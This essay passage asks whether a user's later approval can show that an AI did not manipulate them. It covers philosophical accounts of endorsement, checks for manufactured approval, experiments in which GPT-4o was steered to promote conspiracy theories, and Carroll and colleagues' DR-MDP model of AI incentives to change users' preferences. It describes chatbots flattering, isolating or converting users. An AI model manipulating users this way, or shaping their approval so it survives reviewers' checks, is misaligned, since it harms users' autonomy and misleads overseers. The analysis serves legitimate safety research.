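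Adaptive preferences complicate the objection in two ways. First, they show that approval can have a suspicious origin even when no one did anything wrong. If Nadia's town has no Portuguese teachers, she may decide that she prefers learning from software. Second, an influencer can manipulate someone's circumstances and let the person adapt. The companion chatbot can get its user to drop his friends without ever praising solitude. A year later he may say, and even believe, that he was never very sociable. A reviewer who looks only for messages telling him what to value would miss the manipulation.

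Ronald Dworkin held that you can't improve someone's life by forcing on them something they never come to endorse. On his view, a man forced to pray every day gains nothing from it if he thinks prayer is worthless. Dworkin allowed that people may later endorse what others imposed on them, but the endorsement has to be their own response, so it doesn't count if it comes from hypnosis or fear.

*Liberalism and Paternalism (2009)*, a critique of Dworkin's position, calls his limits on endorsement arbitrary. It also argues that many convictions are fairly unreflective and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. The charge of arbitrariness seems too strong. If endorsement matters because it expresses a person's judgment, that is a clear reason to exclude methods that damage the judgment. But the point about unreflective convictions is good. Dworkin's limits easily exclude the hypnotist, but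 it is much less clear what they imply about a tutor that makes someone feel talented, or a public campaign that makes smoking embarrassing.

### Brainwashing and prior consent

Carter's condition accepts consent given after the interference, so she makes an exception for "warping". Without it, a brainwasher could satisfy the condition by also implanting approval of the brainwashing. But calling a change warping already implies that something was wrong with it, so a reviewer who wants to use the exception needs some other way to tell warping from ordinary change.

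Chwang discusses the problem under the heading of mind control. He imagines a mad scientist who accosts bystanders and brainwashes them into consenting afterwards to whatever he does. A realistic case is a religious cult whose children grow up to approve of the restrictions it placed on them.

He first suggests that brainwashing may just be a special case of people changing their minds. If someone refuses on Monday and approves on Friday, we need a rule for deciding which opinion counts more. We need one even if we accept only prior consent, because people also waver before an operation. Any sensible rule would prefer the opinion someone had before the brainwashing. But as Chwang notes, this doesn't work for the cult's children, who grew into their views and never had an earlier opinion to prefer.

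For them Chwang relies on his view that some ways of causing consent are illegitimate. Brainwashing is one of these because it skips the person's rational processes. If the scientist brainwashes you today into agreeing to something that will happen tomorrow, your prior consent is worthless, but nobody concludes that prior consent in general is worthless. Chwang therefore argues that the objection counts in principle against both kinds of consent or against neither.

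A bad cause can invalidate consent given before or after an influence. Later consent is more vulnerable because the influence itself can invalidate it, even if nobody intends that. To invalidate prior consent, someone has to influence the person separately beforehand, as an AI can when it words its own consent request.

This difference is easy to overlook in debates about paternalism because many of the examples are physical. If you pull a stranger back from an unsafe bridge, you don't affect his judgment, so he can assess what you did as well as he could have before. Chwang uses this example to show that mind control doesn't always undermine later consent, and he is right about that. But manipulation affects judgment itself. The flattery affected Nadia's opinion of her own abilities, and she relies on that opinion when she decides whether the flattery harmed her.

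Chwang also says that he leaves it vague which chains of causes are legitimate. His one criterion is that the cause should not bypass a person's rational faculties. This is close to the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, so a reviewer who applied it to Nadia's approval would face the same circularity as with prior consent.

### Whether the objection condemns education too

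Good education also produces approval of itself. Children don't ask to learn to read, and adults who love books are usually glad that someone made them learn. Chwang credits the philosopher Haley Richmond with the more general point that in almost any successful upbringing, parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they later approve of the restrictions. If approval doesn't count when the influence produced it, then nobody can meaningfully approve of their own schooling, so the objection is too broad.

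This reply defeats one version of the objection, that any approval an influence produces is void. A grateful reader's approval of her reading lessons is manufactured endorsement by the definition used so far, since it is sincere and exists because of the lessons, but it may be entirely justified. So manufactured endorsement is not in itself a sign that anyone manipulated the person.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that approval can't show the absence of manipulation when manipulated people would approve about as often as anyone else. The same seems true of schools. If nine in ten graduates of a good school approve of their education, and so do nine in ten graduates of a cult's school, we can't use their approval to tell the schools apart. Someone choosing a school would want to know other things, such as whether the teachers tell the truth and what happens to a pupil who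 disagrees. We think well of ordinary education because we know a lot about how it works, and its graduates' gratitude adds fairly little.

Whether teachers give reasons is a better test for telling education from indoctrination at university than in early childhood. Adults teach three-year-olds to share their toys mainly with praise and disapproval, long before the children can follow an argument about fairness. A better sign may be whether the influence leaves people able to criticise it later. Pupils who learn to argue in school often use the skill to argue against their school. But this is a matter of degree, and a group could encourage criticism of small things, such as the food, while protecting its main doctrines.

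We can sometimes say more exactly what justifies an approval. Suppose a strict tutor corrects every mistake Nadia makes in Portuguese. This irritates her for months, until she starts to hear the mistakes herself and is glad of the corrections. The strict tutor produced her approval by giving her an ability, and any native speaker could confirm that she has it. The flattering tutor may have produced her approval by giving her too high an opinion of her Portuguese, which a native speaker could correct. This is harder with values, because no examiner can tell us whether Alice has stopped worrying too much about her health or has just stopped caring about something that deserved her attention.

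## Checking whether an approval was manufactured

Reviewers can test Nadia's approval of the tutor by changing something about the circumstances in which she gave it and seeing whether she still approves. They need this indirect test because nobody can examine her approval as directly as a native speaker can judge her Portuguese. There are five practical ways to run it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
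|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the influence worked and ask again | Approval that depended on not knowing | Approval based on values or standards that the influence changed | People may lose trust in AI systems generally |
| Compare with similar people the AI never influenced | How far the AI moved a group | Which individuals it moved, and whether it did so fairly | Someone has to find or set aside an uninfluenced group |
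| Have someone independent ask | Politeness, fear and slanted questions | Anything the person sincerely believes | An outsider has to see private conversations |
| Remove the AI, wait and ask again | Approval that depends on attachment or constant contact | Lasting changes | People lose a service they may need |
| Steer people in opposite directions | Approval that follows the steering | Whether both options were good | Some people may end up with the worse option |

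Developers should plan the comparison and the two-way steering in advance, since both involve groups of people. The remaining checks also work on someone the AI has already influenced. Reviewers should always record the person's opinion before they explain anything or remove the AI, so they can tell whether it changes.

### Explaining the influence and asking again

This check draws partly on political philosophy. Bernard Williams held that a state with authority over its subjects, and not just power, owes them a justification they can accept. But a state can drill people into accepting its power. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) therefore endorses the "critical theory principle" that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power the justification supposedly supports. Nadia's tutor doesn't coerce her, so the principle applies only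 by analogy, but relying on an approval the tutor produced would be circular in the same way.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes an earlier version that is easier to turn into a test: if you learn that you accept a moral claim solely because somebody's power made you accept it, you have no reason to keep accepting it. So we can tell Nadia what the flattery did and see whether she still approves. The word "solely" matters because she may approve partly due to the flattery and partly because she can now read a Portuguese newspaper.

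John Christman's work on autonomy helps interpret her answer. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, it was not autonomous. On his account, people are autonomous with respect to a trait only if they would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constricted by it, as though by an outside force, and wanting to reject it. Mild regret is not enough, since someone can think his upbringing was too strict and still accept the person he became.

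Suppose we tell Alice that her assistant soothed her because its training rewarded satisfaction. If she now feels that her contentment is something the assistant did to her and wants her old concern for her health back, she is alienated from it. If she doesn't mind, her contentment passes the test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that this test is too weak because it rules out only deep alienation and ignores the many attitudes between that and wholehearted endorsement. Reviewers can avoid the problem by asking Alice how she feels about the change and also recording milder unease.

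They should also ask her about the tactic. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes an earlier version of Christman's account, in which he asked whether a person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Alice may be happy to worry less and still say she would have stopped the soothing had she noticed it.

A change of mind after the explanation doesn't prove manipulation either. Christman discusses the objection that examining a commitment can weaken it. A woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage may badly weaken it, even if she has decided to stay. Nadia might stop liking any teaching method once someone has analyzed it for her. To allow for this, reviewers could explain an honest tutor's methods to its learners in equal detail. If their approval falls just as much, the scrutiny is probably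 responsible.

Aytac also argues that Williams's principle discounts some acceptance that doesn't result from domination. For example, citizens whom the state isn't coercing may accept its justification because its power over other people is part of their social identity. As with the fox and the grapes, there may be no manipulator behind such an approval.

### What happened when researchers told people

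Few experiments have asked people again after revealing how an AI influenced them. The largest covered here is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In its first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had removed the model's safeguards and instructed it to argue either for or against the theory. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

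The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and had them talk to a second AI that rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. A second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people. The AI's arguments raised belief by 11.9 points and the correction lowered it by 15.4, again to slightly below the starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

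This is good evidence that an explanation can undo an AI's influence on beliefs, at least when people get it straight after the AI has influenced them. It's less clear how well an explanation would work for someone who has held a belief for a year and built friendships around it. The correction also included both a confession that the AI had misled people and evidence against its claims, so we don't know how much the confession alone would have achieved. If reviewers told Nadia about the flattery without giving her an accurate assessment of her Portuguese, they might change her mind much less.

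Correcting false statements is also easier than correcting a misleading selection of true ones. In a third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, even though it sometimes argued against them. An explanation that only lists an AI's false claims would miss much of what happened in such conversations.

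*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring approval. In it, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without being told that it was steering them towards a harmful aim, such as making risky decisions with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, the screen began flagging its manipulative tactics for 238 of them. The beliefs of those 238 people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points among people who saw no flags.

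The researchers then told everyone the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and to say whether they planned to follow it. Both groups rated it less favourably than before. On three of the five questions, ratings fell more among people who had seen no flags, so some of their earlier approval had depended on not knowing the aim. They still rated the advice more favourably than the group that had seen flags.

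One possible reason is that a late explanation leaves some of the influence in place. But the groups' conversations also differed, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to back off when people resisted, and this may have affected the advice participants were rating. The researchers didn't measure beliefs again after revealing the aim, so we can't tell whether the 15.3-point shift remained.

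The experiment also shows that explanations can have a drawback. By the end, both groups had less trust in AI assistants in general, including ones that had done nothing to them. It may also be hard to identify the tactics that need explaining. When two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, at 0.01 to 0.11. The flags worked because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the screen displayed that choice. Reviewers who have only a transcript might confidently give Nadia the wrong explanation.

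### Comparing with people the AI never influenced

According to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams's remedy for manufactured acceptance is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Since we can't observe what Nadia would think without the flattery, we can look at other learners instead.

Suppose the developer randomly gives half its new learners the flattering tutor and half an honest one. Two weeks later, the developer describes inflated praise to all of them and asks whether tutors should use it on beginners. If 70% of the flattered learners and 40% of the others say yes, the flattery probably raised acceptance by about 30 percentage points. But the flattered learners may be more accepting because they are now vain about their Portuguese, or because they know from experience that the praise kept them going. The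 comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it measures how much the flattery influenced the learners but not whether the influence was fair.

A comparison group also keeps us from blaming an AI for changes that would have happened anyway. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday problem with GPT-4o. When the AI had a harmful hidden aim, beliefs moved towards that aim by an average of 9.7 points without a personal profile of the user and 10.4 with one. When it had no hidden aim, the average changes were 3.5 points without a profile and −0.5 with one. The 3.5-point change may be due to chance, but if it's real, a conversation with no hidden aim can also shift beliefs a little.

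These averages are weak evidence about any one person. The standard deviation within each group was more than 20 points, so someone who moved 10 points might easily have moved that far with a harmless assistant.

The two groups also have to be alike to begin with. Costello and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI more were easier for the AI to persuade in either direction. Someone who compares users of a companion chatbot with people who never downloaded it could mistake this difference for an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment avoids the problem, but it becomes impossible once nearly everyone uses the same system. Reviewers would then have to estimate what people would have thought if the AI had done nothing.

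### Changing who asks, and taking the AI away

A man who asks his companion chatbot whether it has been good for him is reflecting under its influence. Christman requires that reflection be free of distorting factors that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little opportunity to ask questions. A friendly chatbot's presence may also affect the answer, though it is much milder than drugs or intimidation. Reviewers can have someone else ask him, and ask again after he has spent some time without the chatbot.

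A developer could test how much the asker matters by randomly assigning 100 learners to be questioned by the tutor and another 100 by an independent interviewer. If 88 approve when the tutor asks and 65 when the interviewer asks, then about 23 in every hundred learners would approve if the tutor asked but not if the interviewer did. The interviewer must be free to write the questions and publish the answers, since an outside firm that just reads the company's script adds little. A second copy of the AI isn't independent either, because the same training may have taught it to say whatever makes the company look good.

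An independent interviewer has a harder time explaining the influence well, because they may not know which tactics the tutor used, and the people who do know have a stake in the answer. The developer could hand over its records and let the interviewer decide how to describe them. Nadia should also be able to refuse to let an outsider read her conversations.

Removing the AI is most useful where reviewers suspect dependence. If the lonely man spends a month without his chatbot and sees his old friends again, he may judge the chatbot differently. Reviewers should ask him several times, because in the first week he may simply miss it. Since the chatbot may be his only daily company, he should be free to end the break early. People who can't bear to be without the chatbot will probably drop out first, so the results would understate how dependent users are.

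Even if he still approves after a month, his approval may be manufactured. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI advice changed people's beliefs and the changes lasted after the adviser was gone, and the false answers in the Swedish choice blindness experiments still had some effect a week later. Fading approval is equally ambiguous, since people also lose enthusiasm for gyms and language courses that treated them honestly. It would help to compare him with people who gave up a chatbot that had never discouraged them from seeing friends.

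### Steering people in both directions

Suppose an AI adviser helps people choose between two health insurance plans. Plan A is cheaper, and plan B covers more. The developer randomly splits 1,000 people into two groups of 500 and has the adviser steer one group to plan A and the other to plan B. Everyone follows its advice. Six months later, 84% of the people with plan A approve of their choice, as do 82% of those with plan B. The gap could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points.

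We can learn little from this result about which plan suited people. Suppose each person has one plan that suits them better. If plan A suits 70% of people, about 350 of the 500 people with plan A and about 150 of the 500 with plan B have the right plan, which is about 500 out of 1,000. The total would also be about 500 if plan A suited 20% or 90% of people, because the developer assigned the plans at random.

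But 420 people approve of plan A and 410 approve of plan B, so at least 330 of these 830 people approve of the plan that suits them less. Before we ask whether they approve, a person picked at random from the thousand has a 50% chance of having the right plan. If they approve, the chance is at most 500/830, or about 60%, and it is that high only if everybody with the right plan approves.

None of this proves that the adviser manipulated anyone. Both plans may be good, and someone who would have been slightly better off with plan A can reasonably be content with plan B. The adviser may have steered people by accurately describing the real advantages of each plan. People may also get used to whatever insurance they have. To test for that, the developer could add a group in which an open coin toss decides each person's plan, with no persuasion. If about 83% of them approve too, the adviser's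 persuasion probably didn't cause the approval. If only 60% do, persuasion probably made a difference, and reviewers should read what the adviser told people.

If instead 84% approved of plan A and only 45% approved of plan B, many people steered to plan B would have noticed that they didn't like it. The adviser evidently can't get people to approve of just anything, but the approval of plan A might still be partly manufactured.

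When the stakes are high, it is hard to justify steering people towards an option they may regret. The check is easiest to defend when both options are good, but similar approval rates are also least surprising then. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by correcting the false claims at the end. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 91% of their participants' conspiracy theories as false, so we can't explain favourable ratings on both sides by saying both were right.

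Their participants rated the AI favourably whether it argued for a conspiracy theory or against one. In the first study, they gave its arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 for strength when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They considered it about equally unbiased in both cases, and their trust in generative AI rose in both, slightly more when the AI had promoted the theory. These ratings would not help anyone work out which participants the AI had misled. Finding an argument strong isn't quite the same as approving of how the AI persuaded you, but companies routinely collect similar ratings. The evidence of deception came from the transcripts, where 26.5% of the checkable claims in favour of the theories were false.

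Participants' initial views also need to leave room for movement in both directions. Shen and colleagues gave some participants an AI with a hidden aim that was good for them, such as getting them to seek support from other people, and found no clear movement towards it. They suggest that many participants may already have agreed with such aims. Someone who tested only harmful and beneficial aims might wrongly conclude that people resist steering unless it is harmful. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing theories that participants were unsure about.

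### The explanation is also an influence

If Nadia still approves after we explain the flattery, our explanation may have produced that approval. For example, if we told her that good teachers often exaggerate their praise, we gave her a reason to approve that she might not have thought of herself. We could explain how our explanation worked and ask again, but that second explanation would be another influence, as would every one after it.

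This regress is a practical problem too. In the first conspiracy study, the correction moved belief by 19.2 points and the misleading AI by only 13.6, so on this measure the correction was the stronger influence. We call it a correction because we think its claims were true, and participants' acceptance of it adds little to the case for calling it that. The fourth study was more reassuring. Costello and colleagues also corrected false claims the AI had made when arguing against a theory, and the earlier fall in belief remained, so corrections did not simply reverse whatever people had just heard.

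Christman bans distorting factors to prevent the regress, and as a definition this works. If nothing distorted a person's reflection, she doesn't also have to approve of the reflection. But reviewers still have to find out whether their explanation distorted her reflection. Few explanations guarantee a result, but a slanted one might raise approval from 60% to 80%. Williams concedes a similar difficulty with his principle, since it requires deciding when power has "produced" someone's acceptance in the relevant sense.

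Reviewers can at least measure how much the explanation matters by randomly giving some learners an explanation that defends the flattery and others one that criticises it. If 80% approve after the defence and 40% after the criticism, the answers mostly reflect the explanation. If the figures are 68% and 64%, the approval is fairly robust to the change in explanation. Varying the explanation fits the 2009 version of Christman's account, quoted by Quante, which requires that the person would not be alienated after reflecting "over a variety of conditions". But reviewers still have to choose the explanations, and both might leave out the same important fact.

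The best reply to the regress is that no single check has to be beyond suspicion. The checks have different weaknesses, so an approval that survives several of them is more trustworthy than one that survives only one. Take the assistant that had manipulated 190 of its approving users (23%) but not the other 640. Suppose a manipulated user's approval has a 60% chance of surviving an explanation, a 70% chance of surviving an independent interview and a 50% chance of surviving a month without the assistant, and that each chance is 90% for the other users.

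If these chances are independent, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of the manipulated users approve throughout, or about 40 people, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the others do, or about 467. The assistant manipulated about 40 of the remaining 507, or about 8%, which is much better than 23% even though no check was very good by itself.

The calculation fails if the same people tend to pass every check. In the worst case, every manipulated user who still approves after the month's break also approves after the explanation and the interview. Then 95 manipulated users remain, and if the number of other users stays at 467, they make up about 17% of those who still approve.

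This is likely when an influence has changed what people care about. Final Alice, for instance, may pass all three checks, because she would answer each time with her new values. A comparison group or two-way steering could show that the assistant changes its users' values, because neither method relies on her judgment. But they would not show whether the change wronged her.

The reply also fails if the company controls all the checks. The company could write the explanation, choose the interviewer and end the break when users miss the assistant most. If it also trains the assistant to earn approval that survives these checks, it may get an honest assistant, or one that changes users so thoroughly that their approval survives anyway.

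## Deciding whose verdict counts when earlier and later selves disagree

Even if a comparison group shows that the assistant changed what Alice cares about, initial Alice is still horrified by the soothing and final Alice approves of it. A reviewer has to decide which Alice's verdict to accept, and a developer has to decide which Alice the assistant should have tried to please.

Alice's story comes from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, who describe this choice with a mathematical model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). We can use the model to work out what an AI would do if its developer always sided with the earlier self, the later self or some combination of the two, but not to decide which Alice is right.

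### How the model works

An ordinary Markov decision process models an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action that may change that state, and a fixed formula called a reward function scores the result. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

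In a DR-MDP the scores come from a person, and the AI's actions can change that person. The model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world.
- *Θ*, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person scores the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions open to the AI.
- *T*, the probability that an action in a given situation leads to each new state of the world and of the person.
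- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

Each reward function scores everything the AI might do, including what it does when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man can say while sober what he wants a barman to do once he is drunk, and he may say something else when drunk. The total reward over *H* steps is a sum of terms *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>), and someone has to choose which θ, and so which self's reward function, to use in each term. If one policy is best by every self's scores, it is the natural one to follow. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

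They assume that the AI already knows all these scores and how people change. In practice it would have to infer both from clicks, ratings or conversation, which also reflect tiredness and mistakes. Any difficulty that remains under this assumption therefore doesn't come from a lack of data.

### Influence as a departure from doing nothing

The model compares a policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI never does anything. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any course their cognitive states could take. Suppose 5% of people like Bob would become conspiracy theorists this year without an AI, and 20% would if they used a certain recommender system. The system influences Bob in this sense even if nobody can tell whether he would have become one without it.

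An AI can influence someone by preventing a change, for example by talking him out of doubts he would otherwise have developed. It can also influence someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that only tries to act as randomly as possible, and whose random actions happen to change people. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for it influences the person, whether or not the AI aims to.

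The definition depends on what counts as inaction, but a video site has to show visitors something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked posts by votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either expose him to them, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Original Bob and converted Bob score these actions as follows.

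| Who is judging | Exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob never wants exposure, even at times when he is converted. Converted Bob always wants it, even at times when he has gone back to his old views. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Exposure every time | Doing nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
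| Original Bob's throughout | −300 | +30 |
| Converted Bob's throughout | +300 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | +100 | +30 |

In the last row, original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and converted Bob scores the next two at +100 each. Over one step, exposure totals −100, against +10 for doing nothing. Over two steps, it totals 0 against +20. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are close to this, since each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

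Going by Bob's final approval is worse, because exposure also changes which Bob does the judging. Even with a horizon of one step, exposing Bob leaves converted Bob to score the result at +100, while doing nothing leaves original Bob to score it at +10. The AI therefore converts him immediately, and original Bob's −100 never enters the total.

If original Bob minds exposure so much, he could score it lower. A score of −200 would protect him over three steps, since exposure would then total 0 against +30. But converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and they could keep outbidding each other.

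Adding up scores from different selves also assumes that their points are worth the same. Carroll and colleagues show how badly this can go with the example of a person who, in either of two cognitive states, prefers that the AI leave her alone. In the first state she gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and in the second she gives them 25 and 20. Influence puts her in the second state, and inaction returns her to the first. If she starts in the first state, leaving her alone for three steps earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximises the total of the scores she gives at each moment will therefore influence her, even though she prefers to be left alone in both states.

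### Planning less far ahead

A developer might limit how far ahead an AI plans, because an AI that goes by Bob's scores at each moment converts him only when it plans at least three steps ahead. This removes some of the AI's incentives to influence people. If an AI needs ten conversations to change someone's politics, training it on one conversation at a time gives it no chance to learn how.

Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the AI's actions have deterministic effects and the change in the person can't be undone. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the unchanged person could give, an AI that maximises the scores given at each moment will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead.

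But an AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because it gets more clicks today even though it loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid this, though a longer horizon could let a system discover how to make people addicted.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last, and its developer keeps retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if its predictions become good enough, it ends up choosing the same videos as a system that plans the whole session, though they say real systems are more complicated.

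### Going by the first self

If original Bob's judgment always counts, the AI leaves him alone. But this works only because most readers happen to prefer Bob's original outlook.

Suppose Bob is already converted when the AI first learns his preferences. Constant exposure is now best by those preferences, and if Bob returned to his old views, the AI would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as the AI keeps him converted. They also consider a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot goes by his initial judgment, it may encourage patterns he might otherwise have come to question.

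Going by the first self's verdict can also turn someone into a person who hates the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Ambitious Derek scores poetry highly, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps pushing, even though poet Derek dislikes the life and scores each step at −10. The assistant would do the same however low poet Derek's score was, because it counts only ambitious Derek's scores.

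Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable, though they say readers may disagree with their labels. The assistant isn't obviously wrong to begin, since Derek knows that poetry may not make him happy, and people often accept hardship for work they think worthwhile. Pushing him for years after he wants to stop is much harder to defend.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an AI. The table shows how each affects Bob, who starts with his original outlook and has at least three steps left, and Derek, who starts out ambitious.

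| Objective | Whose verdict it trusts | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours turning people into selves that give high scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | Ignores all earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Locks in the views people start with |
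| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Rules out teaching that changes people |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
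| Privileged reward | That of one version the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

When the AI is rewarded for Derek's final approval, it pushes him to write and stops at the last step. Presumably it does this because he becomes ambitious again once he stops writing, and his ambitious self approves of all the poetry. An AI rewarded this way can therefore choose when to let a person recover, as well as how to change them.

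Privileged reward includes cases where the trusted self is idealised, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Even if designers choose a good self to trust, the AI may not keep the person like that self. For example, if they trust ambitious Derek, the AI turns him into unhappy Derek because that gets the poems written.

One compromise is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people facing decisions that will change them should take a weighted average of their different selves' values. If original Bob's scores have weight *w* and converted Bob's have weight 1 − *w*, three exposures score 300 − 600*w* and doing nothing scores 330*w* − 300, so exposure is better whenever *w* is below about 0.65. Even with equal weights, the AI should convert him, because converted Bob so dislikes going without. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward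 but say it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice, and Bob's result depends on that choice.

### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. A self is reachable if the AI could bring it about under some policy. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every reachable self scores it at least as highly as inaction. The AI chooses a UD policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

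In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The self in each career prefers that career, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to push Taylor towards either career, so a company paid by a cookery school could have its AI recommend cooking every time.

Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, he thinks people's later judgments of whether they are better off can mislead on their own, because the nudge may have changed their preferences, so he would require people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after. The soothing fails this test because it horrifies initial Alice, even though final Alice approves of it.

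Requiring earlier and later selves to agree avoids comparing one self's points with another's, but it often leaves inaction as the AI's only option. Original Bob rejects exposure because he scores it at −300 over three steps and inaction at +30. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises ParetoUD as so conservative that it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is its main weakness, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

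The rule also gives a veto to selves that nobody intends to create. Suppose Nadia wants to learn Portuguese, but her tutor could bore her so badly that she came to hate it. The Nadia who hates Portuguese is then a reachable self, and she may rate any lessons as worse than the tutor doing nothing. If she does, the rule prevents the tutor from teaching Nadia at all.

The ParetoUD rule can also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. Charlie then feels worse, because he is anxious and still misses his target, and his score at that moment falls from −1 to −5. ParetoUD still allows this because, whatever his target, Charlie would rather drink two units than one, and his anxious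 self counts the anxiety against both options. No self scores the change from calm to anxious, because people in the model can't directly score being turned from one self into another, a limitation Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

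Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. Three nudges score −300 by tired Diana's judgment, +300 by energetic Diana's, and +100 by her judgment at each moment. But many people who think the AI shouldn't convert Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the model's states, actions, probabilities and scores can get both right, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike.

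Carroll and colleagues allow that nudging Diana may be wrong, since she may have good reason to want some peace. Their argument requires only that the cases could differ. They also show that once someone has decided how to evaluate the different selves, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward. Someone still has to decide whose verdict counts before taking that step, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

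One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Conspiracy theories often change people's minds with false claims, whereas exercise does give many people energy. We could include this difference by scoring outcomes by what Bob would want if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. If converted Bob wants more conspiracy theories only because he believes them, correcting his beliefs may settle his case.

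This reply works well when the change depends on false beliefs, but it already assumes that true beliefs should have more authority. It also doesn't settle Alice's case if she knows all the facts about her diet and simply cares less about her health. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI used for many purposes would encounter too many kinds of change for its developers to record everything that matters about each.

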